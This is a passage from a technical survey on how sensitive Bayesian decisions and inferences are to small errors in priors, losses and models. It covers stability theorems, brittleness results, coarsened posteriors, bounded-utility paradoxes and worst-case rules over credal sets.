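The pair (L, H) is strongly stable if, for every choice of these sequences and decisions, the largest excess loss that persists as n grows goes to zero as ε goes to zero. If this holds only for some choice of near-optimal decisions, the pair is weakly stable. Otherwise it is unstable. Kadane and Chuang also let the loss function vary, but prove that uniformly small errors in the loss do not affect whether a pair is stable. The continue-or-pause machine's problem is strongly stable because the definition concerns the loss, not the action.

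Estimating a number θ by D under squared error, L = (θ − D)², is unstable if θ can lie anywhere on the real line. The best estimate is the mean. Suppose an opinion has mean 0 and finite variance, and a share 1/n of its probability moves to the point n. The total variation distance between the old and new opinions is at most 1/n, but the mean rises by n × 1/n = 1. An agent that still reports 0 has an excess loss of 1, however large n is. The same construction works for any other starting mean. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, moves the share to n² instead. At n = 1,000, a probability of 0.001 at one million shifts the best estimate from 0 to 1,000, and the agent that reports 0 has an excess loss of 1,000,000. This is only about a thousandth of its total expected loss, because even the best estimate misses the distant point by nearly a million.

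An unbounded loss does not always cause instability. What matters is how much the losses of two decisions can differ. For squared error,

(θ − D)² − (θ − D′)² = (D′ − D)(2θ − D − D′),

which grows without limit as θ moves away. For absolute error, the difference between |θ − D| and |θ − D′| never exceeds |D − D′|. The best estimate is then the median, and moving a thousandth of the probability to a distant point has the same effect whether the point is a thousand or a million units away.

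Kadane and Chuang prove that a bounded loss is strongly stable with every opinion if it is continuous in the state uniformly over decisions. Uniformity means that, for any ε > 0, each state has a neighbourhood in which no decision's loss changes by more than ε. The proof starts with an interval that contains nearly all the probability under H, cut into finitely many pieces so short that no decision's loss varies by more than ε within a piece. A decision's expected loss is then close to the sum, over the pieces, of its loss on each piece times the probability of that piece. With suitable cutting points, weak convergence makes these probabilities converge. States outside the interval contribute little because the loss is bounded. Expected losses under Fₙ and Gₙ therefore approach those under H uniformly over decisions, so a decision that is nearly best under Gₙ is also nearly best under Fₙ.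 Squared error meets these conditions if the number being estimated and the estimates must lie in a bounded interval.

Bounded stakes alone do not guarantee stability. In another of their examples, one action is right if the state is at or below a cutoff, and another is right above it. The problem is strongly stable if the opinion assigns zero probability to the cutoff itself, but it can be unstable if the opinion assigns enough probability to that point. An agent faces this difficulty if a cable snaps at a precise load and the agent is sure the load is exactly at that limit.

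Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, distinguish two grades of strong stability. For the weaker grade, the agent acts on one fixed prior while the correct prior approaches it. For the stronger grade, both priors may vary, as in the original definition. They also restate a theorem by Salinetti for losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition. Under this theorem, a problem has the weaker grade exactly when, for every sequence of priors converging to the original one and every ε > 0, there are ε-optimal decisions that all stay within a bounded range. In Stanca's version of the squared-error problem, the best estimates diverge to infinity.

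Their agent has already seen some data, and they require the loss multiplied by the likelihood (the probability of the data in each state) to be bounded. This can make squared error stable. Suppose the agent observes θ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, and the observation is 0. The likelihood at θ = 1,000 is smaller than at 0 by a factor of exp(−500,000), so putting a thousandth of the prior probability there no longer has a noticeable effect on the posterior mean. The argument relies on the agent being right about the noise, and Kadane and Chuang saw no reason to trust the likelihood more than the prior. Other data can magnify a small difference between priors instead of removing it. When a problem is stable and the loss is smooth and strictly convex, Kadane and Srinivasan show under further conditions that the best decision is also differentiable, so it changes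 at a finite rate as a little of another prior is mixed in.

Stanca connects these ideas to observable behaviour. Stanca calls a preference robust if the best achievable expected utility is continuous in the prior under weak convergence. An observer cannot see what someone would choose with a slightly different prior, but can slightly change the options by replacing their consequences with a fixed one outside some event. Stanca proves that a preference is robust exactly when choices are stable over suitable sequences of such changes. Robustness holds whenever the options form a compact set of bounded continuous functions from states to consequences, as when an investor divides a fixed sum between a safe asset and a risky one with bounded, continuous returns.

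### Decisions based on measurements

Many agents see the state only through a sensor, and this can create a jump even when costs are bounded. Kara and Yüksel (*Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, 2018) study an agent that receives a reading y, whose distribution depends on the hidden state x, and then chooses an action u at cost c(x, u). They ask whether the lowest achievable expected cost is continuous in the prior over x, and whether a policy designed for a slightly wrong prior is nearly optimal for the right one.

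Under total variation, the answer to both is yes if costs are bounded. Let costs lie between 0 and C, let d be the total variation distance between the two priors, and let β be the discount factor. Kara and Yüksel bound the extra cost of using the wrong prior by

4Cd / (1 − β).

(Their formula has a 2 instead of the 4 because they use the doubled total variation distance.) The regret argument for a single decision gives half this bound. The two priors disagree only about the starting state, and the sensor and dynamics are the same under both, so the distributions over entire histories under any given policy are no further apart than the priors. The total discounted cost of any policy lies between 0 and C/(1 − β). With C = 1, β = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the halved bound limits the extra cost to at most 0.2.

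The optimal cost can jump under weak convergence of the prior. In one of Kara and Yüksel's counterexamples, the state is ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the sensor reports only whether the state is below ½. The agent estimates the state, and its cost is the squared error. Both states give the same reading, so the best estimate is ¾ and the expected cost is (¼)² = 1/16. If the lower state is ½ − 1/n instead, the sensor distinguishes the two states and the optimal cost is 0 for every n, even though these priors converge weakly to the original one as n grows.

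The example also shows how much a wrong prior can increase expected loss. An agent whose prior places the lower state at ½ − 1/n, rather than ½, estimates 1 whenever the sensor reports a state of at least ½. If the true state is ½ or 1 with equal probability, this policy has an expected loss of ½ × (½)² = 1/8, twice the optimum. Increasing n brings the agent's prior closer to the true one, but the extra loss remains 1/16.

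The cost function is continuous here, but the cost of following a policy is not continuous in the state, because the reading changes abruptly at ½. Kara and Yüksel restore continuity by requiring that a small change in the state cause only a small change, in total variation, in the distribution of readings. A sensor that reports the state plus noise with a continuous density, such as normal noise, meets this requirement. If costs are also bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact, every policy's expected cost is continuous in the state, uniformly over policies, as in Kadane and Chuang's theorem. Problems with many steps also need dynamics that are weakly continuous in the state and action.

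Noise could also remove the discontinuity in the sensor counterexample. Suppose normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 is added to the state before the sensor compares it with ½. As the lower state increases from 0.47 to 0.5, the optimal cost then rises smoothly from almost 0 to 1/24. The rise is still steep, and a less noisy sensor would make it steeper.

The difference between weak convergence and convergence in total variation matters in practice because agents often estimate priors from samples. The observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution with probability 1. But they cover only finitely many points, so their total variation distance from any distribution with a density stays at 1. Kara and Yüksel note that estimators designed for distributions with densities can converge in total variation.

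Errors about the dynamics are harder to handle than errors about the starting state. According to the survey *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), continuity can fail even if the estimated transition probabilities converge in total variation. Continuity holds under a stricter form of convergence, which must also hold along converging sequences of inputs.

### Infinite horizons without discounting

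The bound for discounted costs goes to infinity as β approaches 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, show that without discounting, a policy's value can jump even with finitely many states and actions and finite total rewards. In their example, an agent can stay for a reward of 0, or leave and receive −1 in total. Staying forever is worth 0. If the agent leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step, it eventually leaves with probability 1, so the policy is worth −1.

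The stakes in this example never exceed 1, but the agent has infinitely many chances to leave, so a small difference between the policies at each step becomes a large difference over a whole history. With p = 0.001, the agent has a 0.63 probability of leaving within 1,000 steps. A wrong belief about the dynamics can have the same effect. If the agent plans to stay forever but its attempts to stay fail with probability 0.001 per step, its plan is worth −1 instead of 0.

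Discounting removes the jump but can leave a steep slope. With discount factor γ, the policy is worth

−p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At p = 0.001 this is about −0.09 for γ = 0.99 and −0.91 for γ = 0.9999.

Lee and Ryu prove that such jumps occur only at the edge of policy space, where a policy gives some action zero probability. They study language model training, which often uses no discounting. These models give every token a positive probability, so training stays away from the edge. In the example, however, the best policy is on the edge, and every policy away from the edge is worth −1. If no reward is negative, the value is continuous at optimal policies, and policies away from the edge can come arbitrarily close to the best value.

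A related problem affects agents that choose by the values of individual actions. In another state of Lee and Ryu's example, the agent can collect a reward of 1 or wait. It can still collect the full reward after waiting once, so both actions have an optimal value of 1. An agent that always picks some action with the highest optimal value may therefore wait forever and receive 0.

### Bounded utility, ignored probabilities and restricted tails

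Bounding utility restores continuity in total variation, but the bound must be low enough that small errors in the agent's beliefs have little effect on expected utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1,000,000, a belief error of 0.001 can still change an expected utility by 1,000.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a bound has other costs. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for 10 years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. Every exchange looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living at all is below 1 in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of valuing such prospects has at least one of three properties:

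- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some finite payoff with that probability is better.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for an arbitrarily slight drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, timidity is equivalent to utility being bounded above. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life take the agent almost to the bound. One coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent may prefer the first toss, because the extra happy years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away. Its choices can also depend on places it cannot affect. If utility counts all the good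 in the universe and distant galaxies already contain a great deal, the agent is near the bound, and helping hundreds of millions of people adds almost no utility. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even less plausible, since additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

Ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold creates a new jump in how an agent values a payoff. With a threshold of 0.00001, a payoff of one billion is worth 10,100 at probability 0.0000101 and nothing at 0.0000099. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides outcomes. It may treat a ½ chance of ten happy years as one likely outcome, or divide it into a vast number of outcomes so unlikely that it ignores them all.

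Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider tail discounting, which uses the most extreme outcomes at either end of a prospect only to break ties. In their more careful formulation, the same probability t comes off each end. A payoff x with probability p is then worth

x(p − t) / (1 − 2t) for p between t and 1 − t,

and nothing for smaller p, apart from breaking ties. This removes the jump in value. A shift in belief smaller than t cannot bring in an unlimited payoff from outside, and the value is continuous at every belief. But the slope just above t is proportional to x, so it has no upper limit. The ranking of options still changes abruptly at the threshold, where any gain with a probability just above t beats every gain, however large, with a probability just below it.

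Ignored risks can also add up. If an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 ignores a 0.000009 chance of disaster in each of 100,000 independent decisions, the probability of at least one disaster is about 0.59.

Another repair keeps utility unbounded but restricts the tails of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the expectation of u² is at most M² under every belief the agent may hold. Two such beliefs at total variation distance d then differ in expected utility by at most 2M√d. With M = 10, a distance of 0.001 changes expected utility by at most about 0.63. Because of the square root, the distance must be a hundred times smaller to make this bound ten times smaller. The restriction excludes a payoff of 1/d² with probability d when d is small, since that payoff makes the expectation of u² equal to 1/d³. However, the restriction is a claim about events too rare to appear in most samples. After a thousand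 observations, an agent could easily have missed an outcome with probability 0.0001, whatever its payoff. Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward raise the same difficulty.

Accepting recklessness avoids these restrictions but conflicts with other plausible principles. Beckstead and Thomas choose a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of it is better than some sure payoff x₀, then x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble that pays xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than each of its possible outcomes. Whatever the gamble paid, the agent would rather exchange the result for a new gamble of the same kind. A reckless agent also prefers any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. Its choice can therefore change when that probability rises from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

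An agent may also be unsure whether its utility should be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories of value, any positive credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Even 99.9% confidence in a bound then gives no protection. To avoid recklessness, the agent needs either complete confidence in the bound or another way of handling uncertainty about value.

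## Learning from data when nearby priors disagree

Updating divides by the probability of the evidence, so improbable evidence can turn a small difference between two priors into a large difference between their posteriors, even when every payoff is bounded.

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair and then tosses it 20 times. Whatever sequence comes up, a fair coin had a probability of only 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of producing it. A second agent gives the fair coin a probability of 0.999 and reserves 0.001 for a rival hypothesis, on which the coin would certainly produce exactly that sequence. The two priors are a total variation distance of 0.001 apart. After the tosses, the second agent's odds for the rival are

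(0.001 × 1) / (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 1,000.

The second agent is now 99.9% sure of the rival, and the first is still certain that the coin is fair.

Only the relative sizes of the hypotheses' likelihoods (the probabilities they give to the data) affect the posterior, so we can divide them all by the largest. Let Z be the average of these scaled likelihoods under the prior. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that if two priors are a total variation distance d apart, their posteriors are at most 2d/Z apart. The factor of 2 is in fact unnecessary. For any event X, let a and b be the prior averages of the scaled likelihood over the hypotheses in X and outside X, so that a + b = Z, and let a′ and b′ be the same quantities for the second prior. The posterior probabilities of X then differ by

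a/(a + b) − a′/(a′ + b′) = [b′(a − a′) + a′(b′ − b)] / [(a + b)(a′ + b′)].

Neither a − a′ nor b′ − b can exceed d, so the difference is at most d/Z. According to Sprungk, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had already shown in 1986 that the steepest slope is exactly 1/Z if the prior gives no single hypothesis positive probability. In the coin example, Z is one in a million under the first prior, so the bound is informative only for priors less than a millionth apart.

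More data usually makes Z smaller and the slope steeper. This is compatible with the familiar result that enough data makes the prior irrelevant, because that result requires a prior with some weight in every neighbourhood of the truth, and a small change can remove that weight. For example, one agent might have a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and another the same prior without the values between 0.4995 and 0.5005. These priors are 0.001 apart in total variation distance. If the coin is fair, the first agent's posterior concentrates at 0.5 and the second's at the edges of the gap, so the distance between them approaches 1. But the agents' estimates differ by only about 0.0005, which is harmless if payoffs vary smoothly with the coin's bias.

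### The brittleness theorems

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows that slight distortions of an ordinary model can do far more damage. An agent wants to estimate a feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean or the probability that a load exceeds a safety margin. The agent's model is a family of distributions indexed by a parameter θ, with a prior over θ. The agent observes n independent draws, each to within a distance δ, the resolution of the data.

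Owhadi and colleagues keep the weights on θ fixed and change each distribution in the family by less than α, in either total variation or the Prokhorov metric. They assume that the probability of landing within δ of any given point shrinks to zero with δ, uniformly over the family, which is true of most models of continuous quantities. For every α > 0, there is then a resolution below which the changed models' estimates cover the whole range possible under the original model, for any dataset of any size. Two agents with almost identical models can therefore see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

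In their example, the unknown distribution is on the interval from 0 to 1, and the agent wants to estimate its mean. Values of θ near 1 put most of the probability near 1, values near 0 put it near 0, and the prior over θ is uniform. The agent sees one draw, at ½, and its posterior estimate of the mean is ½. Now suppose we multiply the density of every distribution with θ below 0.999 by 10⁻⁹ in a narrow notch around ½. This changes each distribution by a total variation distance proportional to the width of the notch, which can be as small as we like if the resolution is fine enough. The distributions with θ above 0.999 rarely produce a draw near ½, but the notched ones now do so far less often. After the same draw, the posterior odds for θ above 0.999 are therefore over 1,000 to 1, and the estimate of the mean is close to 1. Notching the distributions with θ above 0.001 instead gives an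 estimate close to 0.

More data does not help, because the likelihood of a dataset is the product of the likelihoods of its points. A notch around one point can make the whole dataset nearly impossible, so the required resolution does not depend on the number of points.

A second theorem covers priors that agree exactly on many features of the unknown distribution. In Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, the priors agree on the first k moments, which are the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ. However large k and n are, the posterior estimate of the mean can still range from 0 to 1 at a fine enough resolution. For a single observation and a uniform prior over the possible moments, every prior in the class starts with an estimate of ½, and the highest posterior estimate is at least

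1 − 4e (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

With k = 1, the formula guarantees an estimate of at least 0.9 once δ falls to about one millionth. With k = 10, δ must fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far finer than any instrument can measure. Once the priors agree on ten moments, the formula therefore gives no reason to fear brittleness at ordinary resolutions, though it does not prove that coarser data are safe.

We might try to exclude notches by requiring every distribution in the model to give the observed data a probability within a factor c of some reference value. Owhadi and colleagues work out a case in which the highest possible estimate of the probability that X is at least ¾ is ½ before the data arrive. As the resolution becomes finer, the highest posterior estimate approaches

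c² / (1 + c²),

which is 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10. The likelihoods of two hypotheses can differ by a factor of c², which turns even odds into odds of c² to 1. At c = 1 the data have the same probability under every hypothesis, so the estimates are stable but the agent learns nothing. If the factor applies to each of n data points separately, the odds become c²ⁿ to 1. Even with c = 1.01, the highest estimate is 0.88 after 100 points and practically 1 after 1,000. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

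### Distortions chosen after the data

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but object that nobody could write down the distorted models before seeing the data. In one example, four observations lie between 0.15 and 0.40, and an ordinary model estimates a parameter at 0.26 when its true value is 0.30. They then set the density to zero around the four observations for every parameter value below 0.99. The estimate jumps above 0.99, although at 0.99 the probability that all four observations would be 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸. A statistician may well doubt that a distribution has exactly the assumed shape, but has no reason to expect gaps exactly where the data will fall.

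Owhadi and colleagues reply that Bayesian sensitivity analysis always involves searching for the worst prior after seeing the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also argue that the bad priors are not isolated, because the number of directions in which the posterior is unstable grows with the data.

The coin example shows how strong the objection is. Before the tosses, the second agent does not know which of about a million sequences will come up. If it spreads its 0.001 evenly over a million rivals, one for each sequence, the rival that matches the result has a prior probability of only about 10⁻⁹. The probability that the coin was rigged is therefore still 0.001 after the tosses.

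A similar guarantee holds for any two priors chosen in advance. If two agents agree on the likelihoods and their priors are d apart, their joint distributions over hypotheses and data are also d apart. Each agent then expects their posteriors to be at most 2d apart, on average over the data. One d comes from the difference between the joint distributions, and the other from the difference between the probabilities the agents give the data. With d = 0.001, the expected distance is at most 0.002, so each agent gives a probability of at most 2% to a distance above 0.1. If the likelihoods also differ by up to α for each draw, the joint distributions can be up to a further nα apart after n draws, so the guarantee weakens as data accumulate.

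The guarantee holds only if one of the agents correctly describes the source of the data. It does not cover an adversary who finds a gap in an agent's model and supplies data to exploit it.

### Finite outcomes, coarse data and stronger distances

Notches also cannot form when there are finitely many possible outcomes and the distortion is small enough, because such a distortion cannot make a possible outcome nearly impossible. Owhadi and colleagues imagine a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, tosses it 10 times and gets 10 heads. If the other 101 coins are fair, the probability that the drawn coin is the one that always lands heads is 0.91. If the others actually land tails with probability 0.51, the correct answer is about 0.93, so a small error in the model changes the answer only slightly. The error must be small relative to the number of observations,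 though, because small errors in the likelihood of each toss multiply over a long sequence.

Coarse measurements help in a similar way. If an instrument reads only to the nearest tenth, a distortion can hide a reading only by lowering the probability of the whole interval that rounds to it, so the distortion usually has to be large in total variation distance. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that agents with limited information about a continuous world should perhaps use coarser models instead of more sophisticated ones.

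The choice of distance matters just as much. The brittleness theorem compares two models separately for each hypothesis and averages over all possible data, so a difference confined to a narrow interval hardly counts. Sprungk instead averages over hypotheses and takes the largest difference at any possible observation. With this distance, the posterior changes by at most the distance between the models divided by the probability of the data, and notched models are no longer close to the originals. In the example with a draw at ½, the prior-averaged density at that point falls from about 0.42 to almost zero, however narrow the notch.

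### When neither prior is chosen in hindsight

Some instability remains even when both priors are chosen before the data are seen. In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2016) fix two priors, draw data from a true distribution and study how the resulting posteriors are distributed as the sample grows. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51. One agent is certain that the probability is 0.5, and another gives 0.999 to 0.5 and 0.001 to 0.51, so their priors are only 0.001 apart. Each toss raises the second agent's log odds for 0.51 by 0.0002 on average. The second agent reaches even odds after about 35,000 tosses and eventually becomes almost certain of the truth, while the first stays certain of 0.5.

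Reserving a little probability for unexpected hypotheses is a small change that improves a prior, because it lets an agent recover from a mistaken model. But an agent with this reserve and an agent without it can end up with very different beliefs after seeing the same data. Owhadi and Scovel show that one source of this instability is consistency, the property that the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate.

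This instability disappears when the priors are close in KL divergence. The two agents' priors are not close in this sense, because the first gives 0.51 no probability, which makes the divergence from the second to the first infinite. Owhadi and Scovel show that under small perturbations in KL divergence, the distribution of posteriors is stable in the limit of infinite data. However, agents can rarely guarantee such closeness. Many compute their posteriors by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a distribution by random sampling and in general converges at best in total variation. An agent that uses today's approximate posterior as tomorrow's prior therefore has no general assurance that its later conclusions are stable. Owhadi and colleagues add that no finite dataset can test whether a model is close to the truth in KL divergence, which makes such closeness a strong assumption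 for certifying a safety-critical system.

Consistency can also fail when a prior seems to rule nothing out. Freedman gave examples in the 1960s, and he and Diaconis returned to the problem in 1986. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe an example in which an observation can take infinitely many values. The prior gives positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one, but the agent's predictions can still diverge dramatically from those of someone who knows the truth. This measure of closeness leaves out the far tail of the distribution, which can strongly affect the posterior.

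### Lasting disagreement about what signals mean

Acemoglu and colleagues study agents who see the same signals and eventually agree on how often each signal occurs, but not on what the signals mean. In their simplest case, the state is A or B and each signal is a or b. If both agents know that a makes up 75% of signals in state A and 25% in state B, both learn the state from the long-run frequency of a, so they agree.

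Now let each agent have a slight doubt. The first gives probability 0.99 to a frequency within 0.005 of 0.76 in state A, or of 0.24 in state B, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over all frequencies. The second does the same around 0.74 and 0.26. Both start with even odds on A and B. Once they know the long-run frequency ρ, an agent's odds for B against A are its prior odds multiplied by

R(ρ) = f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ),

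where f_A and f_B are the densities it gives to the frequency of a in each state. If the frequency is 0.76, the first agent has f_A = 0.01 + 0.99/0.01 = 99.01 and f_B = 0.01, so R is about 0.0001 and the agent is almost certain of A. For the second agent both densities are 0.01, so R is 1 and it stays at even odds. Each agent is 99% sure in advance that it will learn the state and that the other will learn nothing. If the doubts, the widths of the intervals and the gap between 0.76 and 0.74 all shrink to zero while the intervals stay apart, the disagreement does not shrink.

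Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model of this kind, including one in which the agents agree on the frequencies, has nearby models with lasting disagreement. "Nearby" here means close in the sense of weak convergence. The two agents' beliefs about the frequency are close in this sense but almost 1 apart in total variation, because their favoured intervals do not overlap. If the agents' joint beliefs about states and signals were within a small d of each other in total variation, then by the earlier averaging argument each would expect a disagreement of at most 2d.

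They also give an exact condition for a large class of cases. Suppose each agent's ratio R converges uniformly near the relevant frequencies as the doubts vanish. Agreement then survives if and only if each agent's ratio of any false state to the true one goes to zero at the frequency the other agent expects in the true state. In other words, each agent must find that the evidence the other expects overwhelmingly favors the true state.

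Whether this happens depends on the tails of the agents' doubts. Suppose the first agent expects a frequency of 0.7 in state A and 0.3 in state B, while the second expects 0.6 and 0.4. A frequency of 0.7 then differs from the second agent's expectation by 0.1 in state A and 0.3 in state B. If the density of a difference falls off as the inverse square of its size, R is (0.3/0.1)⁻² = 1/9 however concentrated the doubts become, and the second agent, starting from even odds, never gives A a probability above 0.9. If the doubts are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05, R is already about 10⁻⁷, and it goes to zero as the standard deviation shrinks. Disagreement therefore survives with polynomial tails, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions, but disappears with exponential or normal tails. Model uncertainty naturally produces heavy tails. For example, averaging a normal distribution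 over its unknown variance can give a t-distribution.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, the agents' beliefs come arbitrarily close for long periods before they separate. With expected frequencies of 0.76 and 0.74, it takes thousands of signals to tell the two apart, and until then both agents see strong evidence for A.

### Conditioning on approximate data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a way to update when the model is slightly wrong. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model having produced data whose frequencies are close to the observed ones, whereas ordinary updating conditions on it having produced exactly the observed data. If the chosen measure of closeness varies continuously with the data distribution, so does the coarsened posterior.

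They illustrate this by testing whether a coin is fair, against the alternative that its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of ½. Suppose errors in recording may shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. Miller and Dunson measure closeness by KL divergence, which for a shift of s from ½ is about 2s², and give the tolerance an exponential distribution with mean 2 × 0.02² = 1/1,250. The result is approximately the ordinary posterior with the number of tosses n replaced by

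N = 1 / (1/n + 1/1,250).

If x is the observed frequency of heads and B is the beta function, the probability that the coin is fair is then about

1 / [1 + 2ᴺ B(1 + Nx, 1 + N(1 − x))].

Suppose a fair coin appears to land heads 51% of the time because of recording errors. After 100,000 tosses, ordinary updating gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the coin is fair. The coarsened posterior, which has an effective sample size of N ≈ 1,235, gives a probability of about 0.96.

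However, the method slows learning. After 1,250 tosses the agent has learned only as much as an ordinary agent would from 625, and no amount of data counts for more than 1,250 tosses. If the records are accurate and the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the agent will never find out that the coin is biased. If the frequency is 56%, the agent does reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but the posterior probability of that hypothesis levels off at about 0.003 instead of approaching zero. Miller and Dunson regard this remaining uncertainty as appropriate when the data may be corrupt, and as the method's main drawback when the data are cleaner than expected.

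For independent observations, replacing n by N amounts to tempering, or raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. In the 20-toss example, a power of ½ increases the fair coin's likelihood from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the rival's posterior odds fall from 1,000 to about 1. Tempering cannot fix a likelihood of exactly zero, because zero to any positive power is zero. Full coarsening can fix it if it treats nearby values as close, because a model with a narrow notch at ½ still produces many observations near ½.

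Later work has focused on making coarsening practical. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows that, in large samples, weighting data points unequally can approximately maximise a coarsened likelihood based on total variation. Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, find that coarsening is robust in many of their experiments but can fail in simple ones, and has no formal guarantee of selecting the correct model. Choosing the tolerance can also take dozens of Markov chain Monte Carlo runs.

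## Worst-case rules and the choice of hypotheses

When nearby priors lead to very different conclusions, an agent may not want to rely on any one of them. It can instead hold a credal set and use a choice rule that considers the whole set. The best-known such rules judge each action by its worst case. Under these rules, an action's value changes gradually with small changes in the credal set, but adding a single far-fetched hypothesis can overturn the choice.

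The argument for worst-case rules starts from the difficulty of justifying a single prior. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) reports the view of Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that, without frequency data or a real symmetry, it may be more rational to admit this difficulty than to commit to one prior for the sake of coherence.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single prior supports both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires the same of yellow, but the two must add up to 2/3. Maximin agrees with both preferences if the credal set lets the probability of black be anything from 0 to 2/3. For bets that pay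 1, the minimum expectation is then 1/3 on red and 0 on black, and 2/3 on "black or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow".

### The main rules

Let C be the credal set and EU_P(a) the expected utility of action a under P. Two of the following rules are permissive, meaning they may allow several actions without ranking them.

- Maximin over states picks the action with the highest value of min over s of u(a, s). It uses no probabilities.
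- Maximin over a credal set, also called Gamma-maximin, picks the action with the highest value of min over P in C of EU_P(a). If C contains every distribution, this is maximin over states.
- Minimax regret picks the action with the lowest value of max over P in C of Σ P(s) [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]. The term in brackets is how much better the agent could have done in state s.
- E-admissibility permits an action a if, for at least one P in C, EU_P(a) ≥ EU_P(b) for every action b.
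- Maximality permits an action a unless some b has EU_P(b) > EU_P(a) for every P in C.

Troffaes compares most of these rules on the coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Besides the two one-sided bets and the hedge, the agent can now take a sure payment of 2.35. Maximin selects the payment, since its lower expectation is 2.35 and the hedge's is 2.28. Minimax regret also selects it, since its largest expected regret is 1.65, against 1.72 for the hedge. But the payment is not the best option under any single prior, because one of the bets is worth at least 2.40 at every probability of heads. E-admissibility therefore permits only the three bets. Maximality also permits the payment, since no single bet beats it under every distribution. Troffaes doubts that the payment should be permitted, because an agent that takes the bet on tails with probability 0.2 and the hedge with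 probability 0.8 gets 2.40 on average whichever way the coin lands. If the agent can randomise freely, E-admissibility and maximality agree.

*Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) argues for focusing on the worst case because nothing ranks one member of the credal set as more likely than another. The only way to ensure a small expected loss is then to make the largest expected loss small. Troffaes describes maximin as the best play against an imaginary opponent who picks the distribution. A real opponent with its own aims raises further problems. Minimax regret suits an agent that also cares about missed opportunities. The permissive rules appeal to those who think a choice should not go beyond the evidence.

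Worst-case reasoning treats every distribution in the set as equally serious and every distribution outside it as impossible. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, object to this sharp boundary. If an agent thinks an item may be broken with probability 0.001 or 0.01, it is hard to see why the agent should exclude all other values.

### Small changes to a credal set

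Let h be the Hausdorff distance between two credal sets, measured with total variation distance, and let R be the range of a payoff f. In these units, Cattaneo's theorem on Hausdorff distance gives the bound

|E̲₁(f) − E̲₂(f)| ≤ Rh.

No smaller multiple of h would work for every payoff. For example, if the upper limit on the continue-or-pause machine's probability of harm rises from 0.12 to 0.20, the lower expectation of continuing falls by 0.8, from −0.2 to −1.

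An agent that uses a slightly wrong credal set loses at most 2Rh in lower expectation, just as one that uses a slightly wrong single prior loses at most 2Rh in expectation. In both cases, the agent's action can still jump at a tie. For example, the machine switches from continuing to pausing as the upper limit crosses 0.1.

*Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) proves related results for linear problems with uncertain data. When the uncertainty set changes, the best worst-case value and the set of solutions within ε of the best each change by at most a fixed multiple of the Hausdorff distance between the old and new uncertainty sets. This helps a planner who can adjust a plan gradually, but with only two actions, the set of nearly optimal actions still gains or loses an action all at once.

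### Adding and removing hypotheses

Suppose every model in an agent's credal set implies that action A yields 1, while action B always yields 0.5. Someone then proposes a new model under which A yields −100. A Bayesian who gives the new model a weight of 0.001 values A at

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899

and keeps choosing it. The Bayesian would switch to B only if the new model's weight rose above 0.5/101, or about 0.005.

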